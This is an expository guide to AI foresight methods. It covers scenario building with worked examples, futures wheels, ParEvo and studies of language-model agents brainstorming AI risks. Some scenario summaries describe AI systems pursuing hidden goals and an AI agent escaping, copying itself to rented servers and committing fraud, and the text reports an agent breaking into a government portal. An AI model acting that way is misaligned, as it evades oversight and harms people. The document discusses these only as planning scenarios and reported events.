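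A facilitator can guard against participants dismissing arguments as products of a worldview by leaving worldviews until late in the discussion. One participant first restates the other's argument until the other accepts the summary. They then find the premise they dispute and decide whether it is a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. If evidence could bear on it, they look for that evidence or ask a specialist. The facilitator asks about worldviews only if they still disagree, and asks both of them, because the person who expects the world to change slowly also has a worldview. If they still expect different futures, the group can describe both in enough detail to plan for each, without having to choose between them.

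## Building scenarios of AI futures

A scenario is a consistent account of one way the future could go, written for planning rather than as a forecast. Planners usually write several, because readers tend to treat a single scenario as the expected future. A good set includes the futures that different people expect, such as AI changing the world slowly or causing a sudden break, so that they can discuss what to do in each.

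### From driving forces to a handful of stories

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. List the driving forces, meaning anything that could change how the future turns out, such as the supply of chips or public opinion.
2. Keep the forces that are both important and uncertain. An ageing population matters a great deal to the labour market, but it is fairly predictable, so it can be part of the background in every scenario.
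3. Give each remaining force two or more possible values.
4. Strike out combinations that make no sense.
5. Choose a few of the others and write them up as stories.

In the simplest version, a group keeps two forces and gives each two possible values. For AI, the forces might be the speed of progress and the number of organisations with the best systems.

| | A few organisations have the best systems | Many organisations have comparable systems |
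|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Large firms sell a mature product, much like office software | Local firms adapt cheap tools to local needs |
| **Fast progress** | Governments come to depend on one or two companies | Powerful tools spread faster than defences against them |

A group can fill in this grid in an afternoon. But the grid leaves out whether the systems do what their owners intend, so a safe world and a dangerous one can end up in the same box. Planners who want to include more forces use morphological analysis, which the Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed. They draw a table with a column for each force and combine one value from every column.

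Suppose a regional council is planning for AI in 2035 and keeps four forces:

| Progress | Who has the best systems | Control | International relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | One company | Systems usually act as intended | A binding agreement limits who may hold the best systems |
| Steady | Several companies | Systems often do not | Open rivalry |
| Very fast | Anyone who downloads them | | |

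This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. The council identifies incompatible pairs of values and removes every combination that contains such a pair.

| Pair | Reason for striking it out | Newly removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download + binding agreement | The agreement limits who may hold the systems | 6 | 30 |
| Slow progress + one company | Rivals would catch up | 4 | 26 |
| Very fast progress + anyone can download | The leader would keep its best systems to itself | 2 | 24 |
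| Slow progress + binding agreement | Governments would not bother | 2 | 22 |

The third pair occurs in four combinations, but the council had already removed two of them because of the first pair.

Only the first pair is a contradiction. The other pairs are excluded because of guesses about how people would behave, and a council member could argue that governments sign agreements more readily when little is at stake. If the council accepted this and dropped the last rule, it would restore two combinations. Writing down the reason for each exclusion allows members to raise such objections.

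Checking pairs saves a lot of work in larger tables. Ten forces with four values each produce more than a million combinations but only 720 pairs. The council still has 22 combinations, which is too many for people to read as stories. It has to pick four or five that differ sharply, using judgment because there is no formula for the choice.

### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

Between August 2024 and April 2025, researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, built a set of AI scenarios for policymakers. They started with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about investment, international agreements or safety research. They then looked for parameters that were as independent of one another as possible. Job losses dropped out because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. Nine parameters remained, each with a yes-or-no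 definition:

- AI agents reliably carry out well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs.
- AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast.
- Safeguards prevent large-scale misuse, such as an attack that kills over a million people.
- A known method keeps AI systems true to their developer's goals even when people can no longer judge their work.
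- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
- Anyone can download a model whose training took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.
- The American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to outpace each other.
- At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed on binding limits to AI development.

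Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The researchers removed some as implausible. They thought, for example, that the two governments would not start an arms race over AI unless AI could greatly speed up research, and this rule alone eliminates 128 combinations. They removed others, such as worlds with powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, because they considered them plausible but less important to policymakers. Because of this selection, the share of scenarios that go badly is not an estimate of the probability of a bad outcome.

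The researchers published their rules, so outsiders can check them, and some do not work as printed. The rule about downloadable models excludes the cases where safeguards fail, which the researchers meant to keep. Another rule excludes every world in which AI does not greatly speed up research and nobody can reliably keep it true to its developer's goals. Taken literally, this rules out the world of 2025 and one of the project's own scenarios. The stories must have come from the researchers' judgement at least as much as from the table, which fits their description of the approach as blended and pragmatic.

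The researchers grouped what was left into about ten narratives and showed drafts to 20 experts from universities, civil society and government. They invited nobody with a direct industry affiliation. The researchers had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some reviewers thought the two powers might settle into lasting distrust, so the researchers added a second ending to that scenario. They decided against giving each scenario a probability because they wanted readers to take every scenario seriously.

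The finished set has five scenarios with two endings each, which Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, tell period by period.

| Scenario | Main story | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Data and money run short, and progress stalls | Cheap, useful AI spreads calmly | Criminals exploit downloadable models |
| Big AI | A few American firms dominate | AI agents do much of the office work | The firms force governments to back down |
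| Diplomacy | An escaped AI agent frightens governments into cooperating | A treaty licenses a few developers | A pause on public releases starts to erode |
| Arms Race | The United States and China run secret state projects | War over Taiwan | An uneasy truce between three blocs |
| Take-off | AI speeds up its own development | Abundance, with machines helping to govern | AI systems pursue hidden goals |

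For readers in a hurry, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* arranges the five scenarios on a grid with two axes, the speed of progress and how concentrated development is. The grid is only a way to present the scenarios, which were produced by a longer method.

### How the stories compare with 2026

These stories are unusually easy to check because they have dates. In the Plateau story, a shortage of data and investment stops companies from training ever-larger models by late 2026. But by then, five American technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, most of it connected with data centres, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). This version of the story was wrong, although progress could still stall later.

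The Take-off story has held up better. In it, AI agents double the pace of work on algorithms at the leading American companies by mid-2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by the testing organisation METR, drew on internal company data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the gain probably came from AI helping with research. Improvement on tasks is a different measure from the pace of work on algorithms, but the estimate is consistent with the story.

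In the Arms Race story, an American model discovers unknown flaws in widely used software in the second half of 2026, and the President responds by starting a secret project with the three leading companies. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that it said was much better at hacking. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less certain. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Outsiders cannot check whether a secret government project also exists, which is a drawback of including secrets in a scenario.

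The Diplomacy story has the right sort of events but puts them too late. Its turning point is an AI agent that breaks out in late 2027, copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly by fraud and theft. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal in June 2026, although there is no report that it copied itself or stole money. In the story, an American company first calls for a pause in AI development in 2029. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. His proposal was milder than the one in the story, since he opposes a general pause. The story also includes a hotline between the American and Chinese presidents, which follows the breakout. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"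 dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments would set up a similar channel for AI incidents.

The evidence on Big AI is mixed. In that scenario, the United States moves towards restricting downloadable models in 2027, which helps a few firms dominate. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes American companies switching to downloadable Chinese models because they are cheap and work well. But the House chairmen recommended banning these models from federal contract work, which would be a step towards the Big AI scenario.

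The world of late 2026 therefore contains pieces of at least three scenarios. This would not surprise the researchers, who never offered the five as a complete list of futures. But it means a set like this can hardly ever be wrong as a whole, so readers who want to test it have to test each scenario separately.

### The UK government's AI Scenarios 2030

The British government has made two sets of AI scenarios. The first appeared in April 2025 in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, but officials had developed it in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Taking two extremes for each gave 32 combinations, which they reduced to 13 by checking the outcomes against one another. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

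The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* replaced the earlier scenarios in June 2026. Officials kept most of the structure but made job losses a separate uncertainty, because AI's effect on employment is distinct from how widely people use it. They rewrote all the evidence and stories. Thirteen departments and agencies took part in workshops, from the Treasury to the Ministry of Defence. Sixteen outside experts reviewed the work or gave advice, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle. The published list of contributors includes no panel of ordinary residents.

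It includes two people, Hamish Hobbs and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also advised the Centre for Future Generations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota advised the Centre too, and they wrote *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on a workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted. Scenario sets may resemble one another partly because the same people helped to make them.

The officials scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on the six uncertainties. A high score for access means that many companies and countries compete and that the best systems are affordable. A high score for security means that AI stays under control and serious misuse is rarer.

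| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what seemed plausible for 2030. Even a 1 for capability means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

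Six scores on a five-point scale allow 15,625 combinations, so five scenarios leave out almost all of them. The only scenario with the most capable AI is also the one where AI is least secure and countries cooperate least. Because the officials wrote no scenario in which people keep control of very powerful AI, a reader might conclude that such AI is bound to escape control. A citizens' group given this set could begin by writing the missing scenario and asking what would have to be true for it to happen.

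The scenarios are also gloomier than a forecast would need to be, because the officials deliberately left out any action by the British government so that departments could add their own policies and see what changed. The officials suggest three exercises. In backcasting, a group describes the future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. In a stress test, it asks how a policy would fare in each of the five scenarios. It can also introduce a shock, such as one company gaining a lead that its rivals never close.

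The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used the scenarios widely and keep asking for them. It describes one case in detail, in which the Department of Health and Social Care assumed high capability and used only the three scenarios with faster progress. The department asked what each would mean for patients, staff and fairness, and whether Britain would build its own AI or buy it from abroad. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector, and revised the scenarios based on their answers. Assuming high capability is defensible on recent evidence, but it leaves out the scenarios with slower progress. If a hospital trained fewer radiologists because it expected AI to read the scans, the plan would do the most harm in those scenarios. The published case includes no example of a policy that changed as a result.

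The 2026 scenarios describe 2030, so it is too early to judge them, but parts of them already look cautious. In the two slow scenarios, AI in 2030 outperforms experts in fields such as software engineering, where a computer can check the answer, but is still poor at producing new insights. The middle scenarios are the first to add mathematics to the fields in which AI far outperforms experts. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the company's AI had found with his guidance. AI has thus moved beyond the slow scenarios in mathematics more than three years before 2030.

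Results on other kinds of work fit the slow worlds better. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). In research, the models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the main findings. Because capability varies so much between kinds of work, a single score cannot describe it.

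Events have also mixed features from different scenarios. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in attacks using AI agents from September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Some attackers used cheap downloadable models, and such use is the main danger in the Open Frontier scenario, where AI progress has slowed. The centre said good ordinary security would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

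AI scenarios go out of date quickly, and a group that uses them should expect to rewrite them every two or three years. The first set included a scenario called "AI Disappoints". By 2026 the officials thought it unlikely that AI would conclusively disappoint, and they replaced that scenario with "Slow Burn", in which companies find new uses for AI even though progress slows.

### Using forecasts inside scenarios

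Scenario builders can use numerical forecasts without putting a probability on each scenario. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) examined surveys, prediction markets and models that forecast when artificial general intelligence will arrive. They found that the forecast dates had moved earlier across all these methods, but that they depend heavily on the question asked. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Few of these forecasts can be checked yet, so nobody knows which methods work well.

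Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios, rather than build policy around a single predicted date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They ask whether a war is plausible, whether it would matter, and whether present preparations would be adequate. The review recommends planning for AI in the same way, including for the possibility that general intelligence arrives within a few years.

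Scenarios can still use some forecasts. Computing power and investment follow trends that researchers can measure, and the Centre for Future Generations used such trends to give its scenarios different growth rates. The computing power used for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, and growth slows later in both.

Forecasts are also more useful if they are conditional. A minister considering a new law cannot judge what it would achieve from a single estimate, such as a 20% chance of a serious accident. The minister would learn more from two estimates, one assuming that the law passes and the other that it does not.

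The review also recommends agreeing in advance on events that should make planners reconsider, which analysts of deep uncertainty call signposts. One example is an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own. Another is AI doing more than half of all AI research. The second depends on information that companies hold, so it is of little use to the public unless they disclose it. Anthropic gave METR access to such data for a 2026 assessment, but removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

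Supporters of rough numbers can argue that scenario builders already judge probability when they call a scenario "plausible" or strike out a combination as implausible. If two group members disagree about an exclusion, asking each for a figure may help. One may mean "less than one in ten" and the other "less than one in a million", and only the second is a good reason to ignore a catastrophe.

### Letting other people make the decisions

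In role-play, participants decide what each company and government does, whereas in a written scenario the authors make all of those decisions. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys ways of thinking about the future of AI, from novels to exercises in which an audience takes part. Avin concludes that none can reliably predict the future, but that they can make surprises rarer and give people a place to discuss what they want. He recommends a more balanced mixture of methods.

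Avin also helped design Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as the leaders of governments and AI companies. In a typical exercise of this kind, the facilitator gives each player a role, some goals and limited resources. In each round, the players decide, for instance, whether to fund research, pass a law or make a secret deal. The facilitator then works out the results and describes the new situation. After the last round, the players explain why they acted as they did.

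Role-play could help identify implausible steps in a story like Arms Race. A player with a model that finds software flaws might start a secret weapons programme, as the President does in the story, or might hand the model to the people who maintain the software, as Anthropic did. If several groups play the same situation and few choose secrecy, that is a reason to reconsider that step in the story. The evidence is only suggestive, because each game follows a single path and players who will not have to live with a war may take risks that a real president would avoid.

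### Why detail misleads

A good story needs detail, but every added claim makes it less likely to be true. If a scenario contains five claims, and each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Yet the added detail may make the story more convincing, because readers can picture how one event leads to the next.

In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates on average, even though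 two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

A scenario can be right about one development and wrong about another. The Arms Race story was roughly right that AI would become much better at hacking in 2026. In the same period of the story, China's AI companies merge into a consortium with the state and stop publishing their models, but in reality American companies were still adopting downloadable Chinese models in November. A reader impressed by the hacking prediction might wrongly trust the rest of the story.

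A danger can be much more likely than any one story about it, because many different stories can lead to the same result. If there were ten mutually exclusive ways for an AI system to shut down a power grid, each with a 3% chance, the chance of a shutdown would be 30%. A group that dismissed each story as far-fetched would overlook that risk. The group should plan for a shutdown and treat the stories as examples of how it could happen.

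Before reading a story, members can judge how plausible the bare combination of values behind it is. If they find it much more plausible after reading, the storytelling probably affected them more than the evidence did. Someone other than the writer can judge plausibility, as the proposal to separate storytellers from insurance underwriters also suggests. The stories should be about equally long and vivid, so that no future seems more likely just because its author wrote better.

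### Policy made from fiction

The Brookings Institution's *The rise of the futurists* goes further, warning that policymakers are using fictional scenarios to make predictions about AI and security. Futurists often ask officials to stop thinking about probabilities and to consider what is possible and how bad it would be. Brookings accepts that this avoids some of the errors people make with probabilities, but says it leaves room for many other biases. One is that people imagine what already frightens them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the British scenarios, notes that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government once used for emergency planning involved terrorism.

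Scenario builders can reply that they are testing plans, just as an engineer can check whether a bridge would withstand a hurricane without forecasting one. If a plan for protecting hospitals fails in a plausible future, the hospitals have a weakness even if that future never happens, and fixing it may be cheap. This is a good answer, and both the British officials and the Brussels researchers say clearly that their scenarios are not predictions.

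Scenario builders sometimes draw conclusions about likelihood that their scenarios do not support. The Centre for Future Generations refused to give its scenarios probabilities, yet one of the main lessons in its summary is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". Its researchers chose the scenarios partly because they were thought-provoking, so the lack of a non-disruptive one is not evidence that disruption is likely. The British officials list the continued dominance of a few large companies among their key findings, although many companies and countries compete at the forefront in one of their five scenarios. Both claims may well be true, and both teams collected other evidence that bears on them. But a minister who reads only the summary could easily think the scenarios had proved them.

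The reply is therefore strongest when a group starts with a plan. A council that wants to replace its telephone advice line with an AI agent can ask what would happen if the supplier tripled its price, if criminals learned to manipulate the agent, or if the agent became so good that nobody kept the old skills. The council can answer these questions without believing the scenarios they came from. Without a plan, it might spend the day debating which scenario will come true, and the most vivid one would have an unfair advantage.

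## Tracing consequences in groups

The council that wants to replace its telephone advice line with an AI agent can also start from that decision and ask what would follow from it, and then what would follow from those consequences. Futures researchers do this with a diagram called the futures wheel. It takes less preparation than a complete set of scenarios because the group follows a single change. Jerome Glenn invented it in 1971 as a student at the Antioch Graduate School of Education, according to The Millennium Project's *Futures Wheel* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of futures methods.

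### How a futures wheel works

A group needs a large sheet of paper, some pens and an hour or two.

1. Write the change in the centre. "AI" is too broad, but "the council replaces its advice line with an AI agent" is specific enough.
2. Ask what would happen next, and write the direct consequences in a ring around the centre.
3. Ask the same question about each item in the first ring to fill a second ring, and about each item in the second to fill a third.
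4. Draw lines between items in different branches that affect each other.
5. Mark each item as good, bad or neither, merge the duplicates, and choose which ones to act on.

If every item has three consequences, the three rings hold 3, 9 and 27 items, so more than two-thirds of the total are in the outermost ring. Those items are also the least certain, because every link in the chain has to hold, as in a detailed scenario. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, tried a fourth ring in a pilot and found it redundant.

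Groups also need a rule for which consequences to write down. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026), teams could add a consequence only if everyone found it plausible. This keeps the wheel readable, but it gives every member a veto, and a discussion of catastrophes could lose the items people disagree about most. A group that cares about unlikely disasters could keep a disputed item and put a question mark beside it.

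### A small wheel for the advice line

This invented wheel has four branches, with one item from each in every ring. A real one would have many more.

| First ring | Second ring | Third ring |
|---|---|---|
| Residents can get advice at any hour | More people claim benefits they are entitled to | Claims take longer because the benefits office has no extra staff |
| The council cuts the advisers' jobs | Nobody at the council learns to handle difficult cases | Staff cannot tell when the agent's advice is wrong |
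| Callers tell the agent about debts and illnesses | The supplier holds sensitive records | Hackers steal the records |
| Some residents cannot or will not talk to a machine | They ask charities and librarians instead | The council's figures show less demand for advice |

The links between branches show problems that don't appear in any single row. If the figures show less demand, the council may cut more advisers' jobs, which sends more residents to the charities and lowers the figures again. If more people claim benefits while fewer staff can spot bad advice, more people will act on that advice.

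Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a related method that focuses on such links. Experts list the milestones on the way to a major event, such as AI undermining democratic politics, and draw an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. Milestones that support many others become early warning signs. Cremer and Whittlestone describe the method as a prototype, but a group can borrow the idea. In the council's wheel, the loss of experienced advisers contributes to several other problems, so the council could track how many staff can still answer a difficult call.

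Sorting the items often starts an argument about values. More benefit claims are good for the residents who receive the money, but the council's treasurer may see them as a cost. Removing duplicates takes judgement too. "Staff cannot tell when the advice is wrong" sounds much like "residents cannot get a wrong answer corrected", but the first calls for training and the second for an appeals procedure. A practical test is to merge two items only if the same remedy would deal with both.

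### Residents in six countries

The Global AI Dialogues used this kind of mapping with ordinary residents. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags) reports that 284 people took part in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia between July and December 2024. Some discussed generative AI, and others software that processes faces. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the sessions on generative AI in Nigeria, Japan and Germany, which involved 76 people in 14 groups.

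Each session lasted six hours, or three and a half in Japan. After short talks and a chance to try the technology, each group chose a question, such as "What if personal genAI learning companions were the new standard in education?" They mapped the consequences in up to four rings. When ideas ran low, the facilitator handed out cards with critical questions and examples of past failures. Each person then had three or four votes for the consequences most worth discussing, and the group placed those with the most votes on a grid by likelihood and severity. Finally, the members described a future they wanted and worked backwards to the measures it would require.

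Ten of the 14 groups chose education. Groups in all three countries wanted AI to make knowledge or services more accessible, but they meant different things by this. In Nigeria, people talked about poor internet connections and the price of AI tools, while in Japan and Germany they were more concerned with whether users had the skills to use AI. A government that read only the shared conclusion might pay for training where people need an internet connection first. Only one group in Germany and one in Nigeria discussed harm to the environment.

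Every group included generative AI in the future it wanted. Groups were free to reject it, but their acceptance is weak evidence of public approval because the participants had volunteered, most already liked AI, and the opening question asked them to imagine that the technology was in use. The sessions on facial processing produced less agreement. According to Ullstein and colleagues, the share of participants who thought facial processing could be part of a desirable future ranged from 75% to 100%.

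The dialogues show that people without special knowledge can use the method. Nigerian and Japanese participants rated their ability to follow the discussion at 4.7 and 4.6 out of 5. Whether the method helps people foresee more consequences remains unknown, because the researchers studied what participants wanted and feared but did not rate the quality of the consequences they identified, and no comparison group discussed the same question without a wheel.

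### ParEvo: storylines that branch

A wheel consists of short notes, and a confident speaker can influence most of them. In ParEvo, designed by the British evaluation specialist Rick Davies, participants instead write online and anonymously. The facilitator supplies an opening paragraph, and each participant writes a paragraph about what happens next. In the next round, everyone reads all the continuations and extends one, either their own or someone else's. If several people extend the same paragraph, the story branches. If nobody extends a paragraph, that storyline ends. After several rounds, the participants judge which surviving storylines are most likely and which are most desirable.

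Suppose the opening paragraph says that the council's agent now answers nine calls in ten. One person writes that the supplier triples its price. A second continues the story by writing that the council tries to rehire its advisers but finds that they have left the profession. A third writes instead that neighbouring councils build a cheaper agent together. The group can keep both continuations. Each participant adds one paragraph a round, so ten people always have ten current storylines, whereas a wheel may triple in size with every ring.

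Davies and researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk have tried ParEvo on global catastrophic risk. The method suits the subject because a catastrophe may depend on a sequence of responses by different people, and no single author has to invent them all. The record also shows who built on whose ideas, so a facilitator can see whether the group explored widely or concentrated on one story. But the selection of storylines is not evidence of their probability, because people may drop a storyline that they find dull, and a slow collapse makes a duller story than a sudden attack. A facilitator could reread the abandoned storylines before the final vote and ask whether any were dropped for that reason.

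### Simulated participants

Fröhling and colleagues had language models fill in wheels. They chose four uses of AI at different stages of development: a companion chatbot, a soft toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app, so far only an idea, that would connect people considering assisted dying with providers. Six simulated participants, or agents, worked separately on each wheel. Each had a one-word attitude, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic". The researchers repeated the exercise 30 times for each use.

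The agents produced an average of 86 consequences for the toy. Removing the benefits left 32 risks, and removing duplicates left 27. For the griefbot, the figures were 110, 58 and 47. The researchers then had 170 specialists rate 110 of the risks from all four uses, and 103 of those rated counted as systemic, meaning their effects could spread widely through society.

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 lay people filled in wheels alone, so the study does not compare agents with a group discussion. Without AI, the experts listed between 7 and 17 different risks for each use, and the lay people between 14 and 20. Some participants could ask an AI system for suggestions, which raised the experts' totals to between 23 and 32 but hardly changed the lay people's.

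Whether the agents' risks were better depends on the measure. When people worked without AI, usually between 12% and 43% of their risks counted as systemic, although all of the experts' risks for the assisted-dying app did. Raters also found the human risks less novel, but more likely and more severe. Small differences are unreliable because different specialists rated the two sets. The agents also had an advantage in producing systemic risks, because their instructions defined a systemic consequence and told them to produce one in the third ring.

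The agents' lists also contain overlapping items. The 21 risks for the companion chatbot include "Mental health emergencies rise globally" and "Widespread mental health decline burdens healthcare systems", which a human editor would probably merge. The proportion of risks to benefits is weak evidence about the technology because it depends on the agents' attitudes. In a pilot where the agents had no assigned attitudes, more than 90% of the third-ring consequences were risks, and adding optimists changed the balance.

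Seven leaders in relevant fields reviewed the risks for the three less developed uses. They found the lists broad, but rejected some items as too vague or as true of any AI system. They also added 19 risks that the agents had missed. One was the question of what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was harming them, and whether a school or the police would hear of it. That question could change the toy's design, unlike the statement "Social isolation among children is widespread".

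### Starting from a list

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, used agents to prepare material for human teams. They started with a few roles, such as developer, user and regulator, had a language model name other people whom a companion chatbot would affect, and repeated the step to find more. Agents playing these roles passed risks to one another through a "small-world" network, which has close-knit clusters and a few links between them. One way of ranking the results favoured roles that connect separate clusters, such as parents, who belong to both home and school.

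In the trial, 40 young people formed 11 teams. Most participants came from non-Western backgrounds, and most used chatbots frequently. Five teams read a list of risks from AI practitioners, and six read an equally long list from the network. Every team then filled in a futures wheel. The table gives the average number of risks per team.

| Ring | Practitioners' list | Agents' list |
|---|---|---|
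| First | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The difference was entirely in the outer rings. Teams with the agents' list also found more socioeconomic and environmental harms (5.6 against 2.4) and more failures of the AI system (3.5 against none). Teams with the practitioners' list found slightly more risks to privacy and security.

Zhou and colleagues counted and classified the teams' risks but did not rate them, so the extra risks may be valuable or may just be unlikely, as outer-ring items often are. The counts also do not separate the risks a team thought of from those it took from its list. With so few teams, one talkative team could noticeably change the results, since 12 extra risks from one team would raise a six-team average by 2. Because every team received a list, the trial cannot show whether either list was better than a blank sheet.

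The researchers did measure novelty in an earlier test without these teams, but only indirectly. They matched the AI systems' risks to 244 that practitioners had produced in workshops, then scored them using experts' novelty ratings of the matching human risks. A risk that no practitioner had raised therefore received no score, however original it was. One of the highest scores went to unhealthy over-reliance on the chatbot, a danger that the researchers themselves describe as already documented. The matching is more informative about what the AI systems missed. None of the AI systems produced a match for 136 of the practitioners' 244 risks.

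### Asking AI for help during the session

Govers and colleagues did rate quality. They held ten workshops with 54 people, most of them familiar with AI. Six teams considered a companion chatbot and four considered a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants. Half the teams had an AI tool that could offer hints, refine and group ideas, and find real incidents. Some teams used a futures wheel, while others used a different method or none. These are the total numbers of ideas:

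| | Chatbot, no AI | Chatbot, with AI | Kidneys, no AI | Kidneys, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 29 | 68 | 27 | 33 |
| Risks | 80 | 96 | 42 | 46 |
| Remedies | 54 | 78 | 29 | 59 |

Among the teams considering a chatbot, those with AI assistance had 48% more ideas in total, with more than twice as many benefits but only 20% more risks. Raters found their risks somewhat more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and more severe (3.56 against 3.30), but no more novel. For the kidney system, the ratings hardly differed, except that the AI-assisted teams' risks were more specific to that use and their remedies more effective. The participants knew chatbots from experience, so they could judge suggestions about them more easily than suggestions about transplants.

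The tool may also have changed how people felt about the product. After the session, members of the chatbot teams with AI were less anxious about the chatbot than the others (1.77 against 2.47 out of 5) and more willing to recommend it (2.74 against 1.97). Govers and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it could be if people had learned that the risks were manageable. But an organiser who wants a group to look for dangers should be wary of a tool that may reassure its users, particularly if the company selling the product also supplies the tool.

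### Wider coverage, and what it costs

A list from an AI system saves a group from spending its first hour on obvious points. One of the leaders who reviewed the agents' work for Fröhling and colleagues said it included risks "that I never thought about in this way". The drawback is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. The trial by Zhou and colleagues can be read as evidence of both the benefit and the drawback. If the agents' list led teams towards social harms and the practitioners' list led them towards privacy, teams follow the list they receive, whoever wrote it. Time pressure makes anchoring worse. One participant in the workshops of Govers and colleagues said that members in a hurry became "less critical of what the tool said".

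Uniform lists are a bigger problem across groups than within one. A hundred councils that each hold their own workshop will think of different risks, but if they all start from the same model's list, they may all miss the same danger. When Fröhling and colleagues repeated their exercise, the mix of topics barely changed, and few new risks appeared after about 20 runs. They tested three models from two companies, and the lists from all three almost entirely omitted the environment. Newer models are much more capable than the ones in these studies and may give better answers about transplants, but they can still give every group the same list.

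People also have blind spots (few residents mentioned the environment), so a group has reason to use both sources. Because the order matters, members can fill in the wheel themselves first and bring in the AI system when they run out of ideas, which is when the facilitators of the Global AI Dialogues handed round their cards. The workshop teams also preferred this order and found automatic suggestions intrusive. If several tables work at once, the organiser can give them different lists, leave one table without any, and compare the results. Marking the AI system's items in another colour lets members check later whether they kept an idea because they believed it or because it was already on the sheet.

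The number of risks a group lists is a poor test of success. The council would learn more by counting the risks that made it change its plan, for example by keeping two experienced advisers or writing a maximum price into the contract. None of these trials followed a group long enough to find out whether the risks it listed changed its plan.

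## Citizens' assemblies and juries on AI

A list of the AI advice line's risks, however long, won't show the council which ones residents would accept in return for advice at any hour. To find out, the council could convene a mini-public, such as a citizens' jury, which usually has one or two dozen members, or a citizens' assembly, which has about forty to several hundred. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey several hundred people before and after they discuss an issue, but don't ask them for joint recommendations. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies and juries, counts more than 1,000 of them worldwide, but only a few have dealt with AI.

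### From the question to the vote

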